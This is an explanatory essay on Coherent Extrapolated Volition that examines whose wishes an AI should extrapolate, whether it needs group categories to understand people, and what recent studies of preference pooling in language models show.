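In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit imagined a society that uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for a long time afterwards. By then the policy has changed so many meetings and births that none of the people suffering from it would have existed if the society had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

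Parfit still thought that the society made the worse choice by using up the resources, and that this was about as bad as if the same people had lived either way. The non-identity problem therefore doesn't justify a builder in ignoring the unborn, but it does mean that which people to consult isn't settled until after the decision.

Yudkowsky found a related circularity in his own proposal. The AI is supposed to predict whether its plans threaten a future that people will value, but its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. In 2004 he was still working on this "order-of-evaluation problem" to avoid an infinite recursion. The circularity would exist even if no one else were ever born, because the AI could change the values of people already alive.

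Some notation makes the difficulty easier to see. Let a be a course of action, P(a) the people who would live under it, and W(P) the course of action that a population P would want after reflection. An AI that consults the future is looking for an a such that:

W(P(a)) = a

Suppose the AI can either spread humanity through the galaxy or keep it on Earth. If the settlers' descendants would wish that everyone had stayed, and the Earth-dwellers' descendants would wish that everyone had gone, neither choice passes the test. Fred's case has the same problem, because he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. But if each population would be glad of its own history, both choices pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one. Carlsmith's dictator, who fills the future with loyal copies of himself, would also pass the test easily.

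One way to avoid this circularity is to fix the list of people in advance. The Arbital comment that lists rival ways of weighting people includes a character called Evelyn, who has many children and wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. The AI could forecast a world in which nobody had built it and consult the people in that world, so that P would no longer depend on a. But once the AI is running, most of those people will never be born, and the people who are born instead would have no vote.

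A more promising approach would be to look for wishes that nearly all possible later people share. Whoever is born will probably want breathable air and some way to change rules they hate, and the AI can act on those wishes without knowing who these people will be. It would have to exclude populations engineered to be content with anything, because otherwise the dictator's copies would distort the results. People alive now would have to decide which populations count as engineered.

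Yudkowsky proposed avoiding this circularity by proceeding in steps. The AI asks present people what they would count as becoming wiser, extrapolates them in that direction, asks the wiser versions the same question, and repeats the process until the answers settle. Only people who already exist can answer first, which is probably the best reason for starting with the living. It is only a reason to consult them first, though, and does not entitle them to decide the final answers.

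### Whether those left out can rely on a later vote

The first base could also correct its own narrowness by voting to admit others, but it could vote to exclude people too. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80% of humanity would be selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to include only themselves. He said that CEV, as he then understood it, did not rule this out. If people who start with a vote can't be sure of keeping it, those who start without one have less reason to be confident of getting one.

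Switzerland once put a question of this kind to a restricted base by letting only men vote on whether women could vote in national elections. In 1959 about two-thirds of them voted against, and in 1971 about two-thirds voted in favour. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the men kept women out of cantonal votes until 1990, when Switzerland's highest court overruled them.

This history gives some support to CEV. If further thought and argument changed the men's minds between 1959 and 1971, a good extrapolation of the men of 1959 would have reached the same answer at once. But Swiss women could argue with their husbands and march on Bern, and a court could overrule the men of Appenzell, whereas people not yet born can't protest and no court could overrule an AI that controls the future.

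Later generations have also gained power because earlier ones died. Nobody had to persuade the voters of 1850 to hand it over. If the AI lets people live as long as they like, as Yudkowsky would have wanted, the first generation may still be alive in ten thousand years. It might choose to share power with newcomers, but death would no longer force it to give any up.

### The case for including every sentient being

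The philosopher Adrià Moret argues that beings left out of CEV should be included without needing anyone's permission. In 2023 he proposed a "sentientist" CEV, which would extrapolate the volition of every being that can feel, including animals and any digital minds that turn out to be sentient. He thinks a non-negligible chance of sentience is enough for inclusion.

Moret compares ordinary CEV to a version that extrapolates only men. Men might, on reflection, care about women's interests as much as their own, but nobody would accept that risk if the builder could include women directly. He therefore sees no reason to accept it on behalf of animals. The risk is greater for animals because of how humans already treat them. If men kept women in the conditions of factory-farmed chickens, people would trust a men-only extrapolation even less. Moret is most afraid of suffering on an enormous scale,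 for example if humans spread wildlife to other planets or run simulations full of minds in pain.

His rule for beings that don't exist yet works as follows:

1. At each moment, the AI acts on the coherent extrapolated volition of all the sentient beings that exist at that moment.
2. Its actions affect which new beings come into existence.
3. Once new beings exist, the AI adds them to the base and works out again what to do.

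Moret rejects the simpler rule of satisfying whoever will exist after the AI has acted. An AI following that rule could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, grant those wishes, and ignore everyone else. Under his own rule, the beings whose volitions the AI already extrapolates decide who comes next, and he expects those extrapolated volitions to rule out that outcome.

Counting people from the moment they exist would be a large improvement for later generations. They would still arrive after some decisions they couldn't reverse, and earlier beings would have chosen what kind of minds they had. Adding people as they arrive also rewards whoever multiplies fastest. A commenter on Tomasik's essay raised this problem about people who clone themselves. If a million people doubled their number every year, they would outnumber eight billion others after 13 years. Another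 commenter replied that the volition of the original population could forbid cloning or give clones less weight. That would stop people from gaining influence by cloning themselves, but only by letting earlier people discount later ones.

Arbital's main reply to proposals to include animals is that if most people wouldn't care about animals on reflection, the programmers have no reason to side with the minority who would. Arbital says it seems fair for animal lovers to spend some of their own influence on protecting animals. This is a reasonable rule between human factions, but it assumes that only humans are parties to the dispute, which Moret denies.

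Arbital describes a scenario to show how horrifying animals' extrapolated wishes might be: animals outvote humanity and make the animals alive now god-emperors over other animals that suffer. Moret answers that the victims would also have votes, and that no wish is stronger than the wish to escape agony.

A deeper objection is that the definition of CEV doesn't fit most animals. It refers to the people we wish we were, and a LessWrong commenter pointed out that a dog or a worm has no wish about how anyone should extrapolate it. Someone else would have to decide what a hen would become if she knew more, and the result might reflect the programmer more than the hen. But CEV includes babies, who have no such wish either. Yudkowsky himself observed that the plan for an infant to grow into an adult is in its genes and its parents, not in its mind at six months.

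Moret accepts that attempting his version in practice may be unwise. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to detect their suffering. A political backlash could also leave animals worse off than ordinary CEV would.

### What a boundary has to rest on

The reasons for leaving out one kind of being often don't apply to another:

| | Is it settled who they are? | Could the AI study their minds? | Will they live under the AI? | Can they object now? |
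|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most living adults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small children and uncontacted tribes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animals alive now | Yes | Yes, but extrapolating them is doubtful | Yes | No |
| The dead | Yes | Mostly not | No | No |
| People not yet born | No | No | Yes | No |

None of these tests picks out all living humans and nobody else. A test based on the ability to object would exclude small children. A test based on whether someone will live under the AI would include animals and the unborn, though Arbital gives this as one reason to include children and uncontacted tribes. Arbital treats the dead differently. It says that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out, and that the living can add him if enough of them want to. The unborn can't rebuke today's builders either, but they may spend their whole lives under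 the AI.

Tomasik concluded that the choice of which minds to include in CEV is arbitrary, and that builders put their own values into the process wherever they draw the line. One commenter replied that the output is not fully arbitrary, because the rest of the procedure rules out a great deal. Both can be right. A builder can give a decent reason for each exclusion in the table, but needs different reasons for different beings, and someone with other values might choose other reasons.

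The best reason for leaving out people not yet born is that nobody can identify them or find out what they want. That reason no longer applies once they are born, so it can justify starting with a base made up of the living but not closing that base to people born later.

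## The reply that understanding people requires categories

According to the reply to the argument against favouritism, an AI could not help anyone if it could not categorise people. Any rule about whom it should count depends on sorting. To start with everyone alive today, the AI has to distinguish living humans from corpses, chimpanzees and mannequins. To learn what those humans want, it has to generalise from people it has observed to people it hasn't, which requires treating some of them as alike.

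Nobody seems to have set out this reply in full in the early discussions of Friendly AI, so this version is a reconstruction from scattered remarks. Lee Corbin came close to part of it in an August 2002 mailing-list quarrel about nations, not AI. Another participant had said that any collection of humans is the theorist's arbitrary choice. Corbin answered that this contradicted what practically everyone else takes for granted.

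The blogger jrtom, in *an AI-informed perspective on stereotyping and labels*, considers labels generally useful and often necessary, but warns against sorting on irrelevant features. For example, someone might cross the road without looking because it is Tuesday and crossing was safe last Tuesday. A single label is also a poor guide to a person when members of the class differ widely.

The reply conflates three claims: that all thought needs concepts, that predicting people needs information about their groups, and that people's values refer to groups.

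### Thought needs concepts, but not necessarily groups

An AI that treated every observation as unique could watch Fred drink water every day and still not predict that he would want some tomorrow. So the claim about concepts is true, but the concepts of water, thirst and a human being are enough in Fred's case. Someone can object to sorting people into Swedes and Yoruba without objecting to those concepts.

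The claim also doesn't specify which categories to use. If an AI knows 20 yes-or-no facts about everyone it meets, it can distinguish 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, kinds of person. A category is any selection of those kinds, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible categories, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these categories are useless, such as left-handed widows who own a bicycle and people with no brothers who dislike cheese.

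Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, makes the same calculation for black-and-white pictures and concludes that any realistic set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of categories. A learner must therefore start out favouring some generalisations over others, which engineers call an inductive bias. An AI cannot avoid having an inductive bias about people, and its builder is partly responsible for it.

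Even a builder who wants to move beyond particular groups has to use some categories. In June 2002, Yudkowsky described an AI that would reach the same morality whoever programmed it. It would start with its programmers' moral judgements and look for their causes. Some causes would be peculiar to one programmer, while others would be emotions that all humans share, as in his 2001 scheme. The AI could then replace a programmer's level of altruism with the human average or the highest possible level, and check whether the programmers recognised the result as a more altruistic philosophy.

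This plan requires the AI to separate the traits all humans share from those particular to a person. It can't do that by studying a few programmers who grew up in the same sort of place. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, reviews how far psychologists' findings about Western students hold elsewhere. One of its examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Americans usually offer nearly half. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter on average, and hardly anyone refused. A team that tested only Americans could easily have concluded that near-equal splitting is a universal human trait.

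An AI therefore has to keep track of where people come from just to find out what they all have in common.

### What group information adds to a prediction

How much weight a group's average should get depends partly on how many of its members the AI has heard from. Suppose an AI wants to know how two groups feel about closing the shops one day a week. It has heard from 990 people in group A, 80% of them in favour, and 10 people in group B, 20% of them in favour.

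The AI could pool everyone. Since 794 of the 1,000 people are in favour, it would use 0.794 as its estimate for anybody, which is nearly right for A and badly wrong for B. It could instead keep the groups apart and use 0.2 for B, but ten people are a small sample and another ten might have answered differently. Partial pooling is a compromise between these methods:

estimate for a group = w × group mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

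w = t / (t + s/n)

Here t is the variance between groups, s is the variance within them, and n is the number of people the AI has sampled from the group. The overall mean is the average across many such communities, each weighted equally regardless of size.

The weight w comes from comparing how precise the two sources are. If the AI had heard from nobody in B, it would guess the overall mean, with an expected squared error of t. The average of n members' answers has an expected squared error of s/n. Each source gets a weight of one divided by its expected squared error, which is 1/t for the overall mean and n/s for the group's answers. Dividing n/s by the sum of the two weights gives w.

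With t = 0.04, s = 0.25 and an overall mean of 0.5, the estimates are as follows:

| | People sampled | Group's own mean | w | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 990 | 0.8 | 0.994 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Group B | 10 | 0.2 | 0.615 | 0.794 | 0.315 |
| Group B, if the AI samples more people | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.994 | 0.498 | 0.202 |

In the last row, full pooling gives both groups an estimate of 0.498, which fits neither. Partial pooling brings B's estimate close to B's own answers. A group's own mean gets half the weight when n = s/t, which is about six people with these figures.

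Partial pooling is also more accurate on average than using each group's answers alone. For samples of ten, the expected squared error is about 0.015 with partial pooling, 0.025 if the AI uses only the group's own answers, and 0.04 if it ignores the answers and guesses the overall mean.

Despite that average, the estimates can be worse for groups that really are unusual. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave a well-known example in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). They took the batting averages of 18 baseball players early in a season, when each had batted 45 times, and moved every figure towards the average for all 18. This gave a better forecast of the rest of the season for most of the players. But Roberto Clemente had started with .400, and the method cut his forecast to about .29. He hit about .346 over the rest of the season.

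If only 20% of B's people really are in favour, they are in Clemente's position, because the AI overestimates their support for closed shops by drawing on other communities' answers. The formula can't distinguish an unusual group from one whose first ten answers happened to be unusual. A builder who cared about B would have the AI question more of its members.

This is good evidence that group information helps with prediction, as long as groups differ and the AI knows little about the people it is dealing with. When groups don't differ, t and w are both zero, and the AI does best to pool everyone because separate estimates would only add noise.

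### Knowing the person as well as the group

The same formula applies to a person within a group. The person takes the place of the group, the group's average takes the place of the overall mean, and n becomes the number of things the AI has observed about that person.

Ruth, for example, belongs to a community whose members welcome only 20% of the changes that anyone proposes to them. She is unusual and welcomes 90%. If t and s have the same values as before, the AI's estimate for Ruth changes as it learns more about her:

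| Ruth's answers so far | Weight on her own record | Weight on her community | Estimate for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.631 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.859 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.896 |

An AI that had never met Ruth would do well to start with what it knew about her neighbours. But once she had answered a thousand questions, knowing where she lived would add almost nothing to its understanding of her.

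CEV assumes an AI near the bottom of this table or well below it. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain-state. Such an AI would need groups less than any psychologist or pollster does, so the reply from prediction is weakest against the system that early writers on Friendly AI had in mind. It is much stronger against an AI that knows a few paragraphs about each user, which is also the AI most likely to be wrong about Ruth.

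Even CEV might not get to the bottom of the table, for moral reasons. A sufficiently detailed simulation of Ruth might itself be a person. Yudkowsky accepted that a ban on sentient simulations could limit how accurately the AI predicts individuals. He also worried that the ban might introduce systematic biases, or stop the AI from working out what people would decide about particular moral questions, including which simulations are sentient. If the builder obeys the ban, the AI models each person less precisely, so it has to rely more on what similar people are like.

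Some of what the AI needs to know about a person isn't in that person's mind. Yudkowsky feared that an AI which extrapolated a baby's wishes from its present mind alone would divert the baby from growing into an adult and produce a kind of super-infant. To avoid this, the AI has to know that it is dealing with a human baby and what human babies normally become, which it couldn't learn by reading the baby's brain more carefully.

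Here the category serves as a standard as well as a basis for prediction. The AI is to help the baby become an ordinary adult because most humans would call that help. Yudkowsky thought that some later civilisation might ask who he was to judge the super-infants' choice.

### Predicting a population without predicting its members

A builder might also hope to avoid groups by modelling humanity as a whole, without modelling individuals in detail. Yudkowsky thought that some wishes of a planet's population might be much easier to predict than those of any one person.

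If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, nobody can say whether he will. But if a million people each have an independent 30% chance, the share who want one will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 30%. In a village of ten, the number could easily be anything from one to five. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet found a similar regularity in the 1830s. The number of crimes in France barely changed from year to year, although no one could have named next year's criminals.

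The banana calculation depends on people choosing independently. For a million independent people, the standard error of the share is about 0.05 percentage points. If advertising, fashion or the weather gave any two people's choices a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, and a larger population would hardly reduce it. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that the AI makes in the same way for everyone, such as one caused by learning about bananas only from city dwellers.

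Yudkowsky thought many individual peculiarities might not affect CEV's result, because they would only add to the spread or fail to line up with anyone else's. If humanity wanted only emergency help from the AI, the AI could look for a solution that was good enough across the whole range of things people might turn out to want. He admitted such a solution might not match any individual's best decision. He would have enjoyed knowing that his own choices played some part in the extrapolation, but he guessed it could work without them.

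This is a reasonable way to decide whether to stop an asteroid but a poor way to decide whether to close the shops, because the AI can learn very little about B from the figure for the combined population, even if it is accurate as a count of people.

Totals can also mislead anyone who uses them to guess what individuals are like. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the standard example in 1950, using figures from the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, yet foreign-born people were more likely to be illiterate than the native-born. This was because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. An AI that knew only the totals for each state would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than the native-born.

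### Values that are about groups

If the AI knew more about Ruth, it could stop using her community to predict what she wants, but it would also see how much of what she wants is about her community. She may want her grandchildren to speak her language, her church to continue after her death, and her country to stay independent. An AI with no concept of a church might interpret the second wish as a liking for buildings where people sing on Sundays and offer her a choir, which would not help her church survive.

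The claim that people's values refer to groups is the hardest part of the reply to answer, because it would hold even if the AI could read every mind perfectly. An AI that removed every reference to a people or a faith from those values would be replacing people's wishes with ones its builder found tidier.

Extrapolation might erase some of them anyway. If Ruth learned more and thought for longer, she might stop caring whether her country is independent. But the AI has to find that out from her and can't assume it at the start. Yudkowsky compared extrapolation to a climb that has to begin from what a person is like now, and most people begin among families, languages and religions.

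To understand a wish like Ruth's, the AI needs her idea of her church, but it doesn't need an official list of members. Her cousin may think half the congregation are heretics who don't belong. The AI can represent both views, just as a novelist can write two characters who disagree about who counts as family. It doesn't have to decide whether Ruth or her cousin is right unless some action depends on it.

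The AI can also understand a wish without being obliged to grant it. Ruth's neighbour may want their nation to rule the one across the river, which Carlsmith would call a meddling preference. An AI without the concept of a nation could not recognise this preference as meddling, because it could not tell whom the neighbour wanted their nation to rule.

### Whether categorising leads to favouring

None of the three claims implies that any group's values should get extra weight. In the shop-closing example, the AI's estimates are 0.798 for A and 0.315 for B. If it counts each of the thousand people once, support for closing the shops is about 79%. If it gives the two groups equal votes, support is about 56%, and each member of B has 99 times as much influence as a member of A. Both results use the same categories and estimates, so the difference comes entirely from the rule for combining the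 estimates.

A builder could therefore let the AI use group information to estimate each person's wishes, but forbid it from using that information when it combines them. Other people could check this by swapping the group labels while keeping every person's estimated wishes the same. If the result changes, the AI is giving weight to the labels. The check would not reveal mistakes in the estimates, so an AI could pass even if it had estimated the wishes of B's people as too similar to everyone else's.

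A ban on categories would be easier to state, but it would protect people less than it appears to. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), a paper on automated decisions, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues explained that a system that ignores people's group may still treat its members worse, because other facts about them can reveal the group. A street or surname may be enough. Deleting the group labels also makes the worse treatment harder to notice.

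French law comes close to the ban, since it generally keeps race and ethnic origin out of official statistics. Researchers who want to know whether employers discriminate have to use substitutes, such as the country where an applicant's parents were born. But France has serious reasons for the rule. The Vichy government registered Jews during the Second World War. In the Netherlands, population registers recorded religion before the Germans invaded, and historians count the quality of those registers among the reasons why about three-quarters of Dutch Jews were killed. A clerk who recorded someone's religion in 1935 was favouring nobody, but the occupiers could later use the record.

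So the danger depends on who can access an AI's categories later, as well as on what the first builder intends to do with them. A builder can reduce it by having the AI calculate group averages when it needs them, instead of keeping a permanent label on each person.

### Categories that already contain a judgement

Whether the AI can describe people without weighting them also depends on the kind of category it uses. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on the complicated values of the person who draws it.

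His example is a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers could then use what these machines had learned as the basic values of more powerful ones. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine with those values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would never mistake one of those for a human smile.

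Yudkowsky answered that the training pictures don't settle whether counting molecular smiley faces as smiles would be a mistake. If the pictures show three smiles, some frowns, a boat and several cats, a category that includes molecular smiley faces fits them as well as one that leaves them out. Hibbard finds it obvious that molecular smiley faces don't count because he knows what he wants the machine to do, but the machine has only the pictures.

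Photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece likewise could not teach an AI whether switching off life support for someone whose brain is largely destroyed would be killing a person. No Greek was ever in that condition, so whoever labelled the photographs would never have had to think about it. Yudkowsky concluded that the central problem of Friendly AI is communication, because people have to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good" before they have imagined most of the borderline cases.

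Some categories of people are fairly natural in this sense. Two builders with opposite politics could agree on who speaks Tamil by listening to people speak, but they would have no similar test for who is an extremist, who is reasonable, or which groups are oppressed. Sorting people into categories like these already favours some of them over others. A builder who tells an AI to extrapolate all reasonable people, for example, has chosen whose values will count, even if the AI then gives each of them one vote.

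"Human" can become such a category too. It causes little trouble when the only candidates are people and chimpanzees. But CEV's extrapolation base depends on who counts as human, and a powerful AI might have to decide whether an uploaded mind does, or a patient who will never wake up.

### What an AI cannot see with the wrong categories

Categories can also mislead when they contain no hidden judgement. Suppose a valley has 1,000 people and two churches, each with 500 members, half of them women. In both congregations, 80% of the women and 20% of the men want a school for girls.

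If the AI sorts the valley by church, it finds 50% support for the school in each. The variance between the groups is zero, so partial pooling merges them, and the AI reports that the two communities have the same split. If it sorts by sex, it finds one of the sharpest disagreements in the valley. Its data and arithmetic are correct in both cases. A builder who divides the valley by church, perhaps because he met mainly the priests, would never learn that the argument is between men and women.

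An AI may also learn a different category from the one its builder intended. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all the photographs held back for testing correctly, but did no better than chance when the army tried it. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, an AI that seems to have learned what devout people want may have learned what villagers want, and it will then misjudge a devout surgeon in Lagos.

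More data about individuals would help in both cases. With enough of it, the AI could look for the divisions that best explain people's answers. It would notice that sex mattered in the valley and church didn't, although someone would still need to have asked about the school.

### People who change when others classify them

People often change when they learn how others classify them, which the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. The weather, by contrast, does not change when a network learns to recognise it. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking contrasted human kinds with things like quarks, which are not aware of being called quarks and don't behave differently because of it.

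His best-known case is multiple personality, which he summarised in the essay *Making Up People* (2006). Around 1970, a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose a condition that doctors had described a century earlier and largely forgotten. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. The early patients had two or three personalities each, but within about a decade the average was 17. After doctors changed their description of the disorder to match, new patients fit the new description.

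Part of the rise could have come from doctors noticing cases their predecessors had missed. This explanation works less well for the growing number of personalities per patient, since there is no obvious reason for the overlooked patients to have had so many more than those diagnosed earlier. Hacking thought the diagnosis had given patients a new way to be unhappy, though he did not claim they were pretending.

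Looping makes it hard to check whether an AI's categories are any good. Suppose an AI sorts children into future farmers and future engineers and gives each child suitable lessons. Twenty years later, most of the children have become what the AI predicted, so its categories look accurate. But it would have got a similar result if it had sorted the children at random, because the lessons shaped what they became. People can also change the categories applied to them, as gay people did when they took over a category that doctors had invented for them and used it to demand that the doctors stop treating them as ill.

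An AI that only extrapolated people's wishes, without acting on them or telling anyone what it had found, would cause no loops. But CEV is supposed to act, and its rules would affect how people grow up. Yudkowsky guessed that displaying CEV's internal reasoning would hurt humanity, because people ought to invent their own philosophies and not ask their extrapolated volitions for one. Hiding the reasoning would keep people from living up to a label they had read in the AI's files. It would also leave Ruth unable to complain that the AI had put her in the wrong category, since she would never know her category.

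## What current AI systems show about pooling and sorting people

No existing AI can read Ruth's brain, let alone work out what she would want after fifty more years of thought. But companies already train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the judgements of thousands of people, and they must either pool those judgements or sort the people into groups. Researchers have measured some of the effects.

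### How many people's judgements become one score

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developers then show people several answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model to score answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Some methods skip the second model and train the language model on the choices directly.

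The usual formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers a and b have the scores u(a) and u(b), then:

P(someone prefers a to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%.

The formula doesn't record who made each choice. If 80% of people always prefer *a* and 20% always prefer *b*, the scores are the same as if everyone were undecided and picked *a* 80% of the time. Developers usually train on everyone's choices together, which is called pooling.

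In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people disagree, the scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. A Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option the voter ranks below it.

Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Poorer students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while richer students would rather read about something else. Suppose there are 80 richer students, 20 poorer ones and three possible answers, with made-up values:

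| Answer | Value to each richer student | Value to each poorer student | Average value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 180 |
| Campus visits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Pell Grant | 7 | 60 | 17.6 | 40 |

The grant has the highest average value but the fewest points, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Each poorer student can give the grant at most two points, so it would still get 40 points even if it were worth 6,000 to each of them instead of 60.

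Unlike simple majority rule, a Borda count sometimes helps a minority. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, but B wins by seven points to six, which spares the minority their least favourite answer. B wins only because C is on the list. The majority could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would give A six points, C five and B four. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate answers for a pooled model can have this incentive to misreport.

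They also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the AI is, so it would apply to a Friendly AI that learned only from people's choices. An AI that could model minds in detail would have more information, but it would still need some way to compare one person's need with another's.

Pooling ranks answers by average value when disagreement is just random noise that affects every answer equally. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the person with the strongest feelings may be a fanatic.

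A developer can at least detect that a pool contains people judging by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested the models on data in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which standard each comparison used, but it doesn't provide a way to resolve it.

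### How much users lose from pooling

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. Researchers published the ratings, with a profile of each person, as *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of these people to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained two of the chatbots further on the earlier ratings. The table gives the share of trials in which people liked each chatbot's first answer best:

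| Chatbot | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| No further training | 22.0% |
| No further training, but given a written description of the user | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, people rated the individually adjusted chatbot only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained on pooled ratings. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that training on ratings from people with conflicting preferences made a chatbot worse for each of them, though they had thought it might.

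The result suggests that the average chatbot user loses little from pooling. It is weaker evidence about the twenty students who need the grant, because a serious loss to a few people would hardly change an average across 530 people. Kirk and colleagues add that people may have returned with questions similar to those they asked in 2023. The pooled chatbot could then have learned what each person liked from the topic alone.

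### Preferences for answers that nobody offered

People can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, illustrate this with a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, users' ratings will not show that anyone wanted a religious one.

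To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday question, such as a request for travel tips, people chose among four answers, most of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. Some contrasted traditional with secular values, and others concern for security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country.

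The researchers then asked 21 language models the same questions. In English, all the models gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive answers, and the range they covered included only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four separate answers to a question, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

Asking for variety helped a good deal. When the researchers told a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", a traditional answer appeared 60% of the time. They then tried to train models towards particular values, such as traditional ones. Training on the original PRISM answers hardly changed the models, but those trained on the more varied answers expressed the intended value better than the untrained model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge picked the winners, so the results show what training can pick up but not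 whether real users were happier.

Earlier studies found a similar tilt in older models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers asked the models to answer as members of a particular group. The models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people.

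*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, compared a model's answers with those of people in different countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country moved its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes by way of stereotypes. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but Zhang and colleagues found that later models still leaned one way in English, and to a lesser degree in French, Italian and Portuguese.

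### Models that speak for groups

A builder who finds that pooling leaves people out might ask a language model to answer for each group separately. In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did something similar. It created "digital twins" of its survey panel members by giving a model each person's profile and earlier answers and having it fill in new questionnaires.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested how well AI models could predict a person's survey answers from eight of their other answers, sometimes with 15 demographic facts about the person as well. The data came from 1,000 Americans in a Pew survey about economic inequality and 1,513 in another survey about national identity. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary statistical model to other people's answers.

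Even with the demographic facts, the median model of eleven openly available ones reproduced only 42% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey, compared with about 82% for the statistical model. The test also included commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best language models in it reached about 60%.

The models understated most of the differences between groups, with a median of about a fifth of the real size. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The models reversed other differences. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models had atheists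 as more likely to say this.

The models reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. A builder who wants to know people's values would need the attitudes.

To find out where the models' group differences came from, Wang, Shan and Ku gave the models eight of each person's own answers, paired with a stranger's demographic profile. In reality, people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments. The median model relied mostly on the profile. Its predictions differed by 51 points according to the income in the profile, and by only 2 points according to the person's actual income.

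This is a fault in how current models use categories. The statistical model also used the labels, but it drew more on people's own answers, so those answers contained information that a better system could use.

An earlier experiment found another kind of flattening, within groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked 3,200 Americans open questions and had four models from 2023 answer as people with the same identities. The 16 identities included Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. By nearly every measure, the models' answers were more alike than those of real people in the same group. When the question was what it is like to be non-binary, the models' answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants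 described more complicated lives, and some used more than one set of pronouns.

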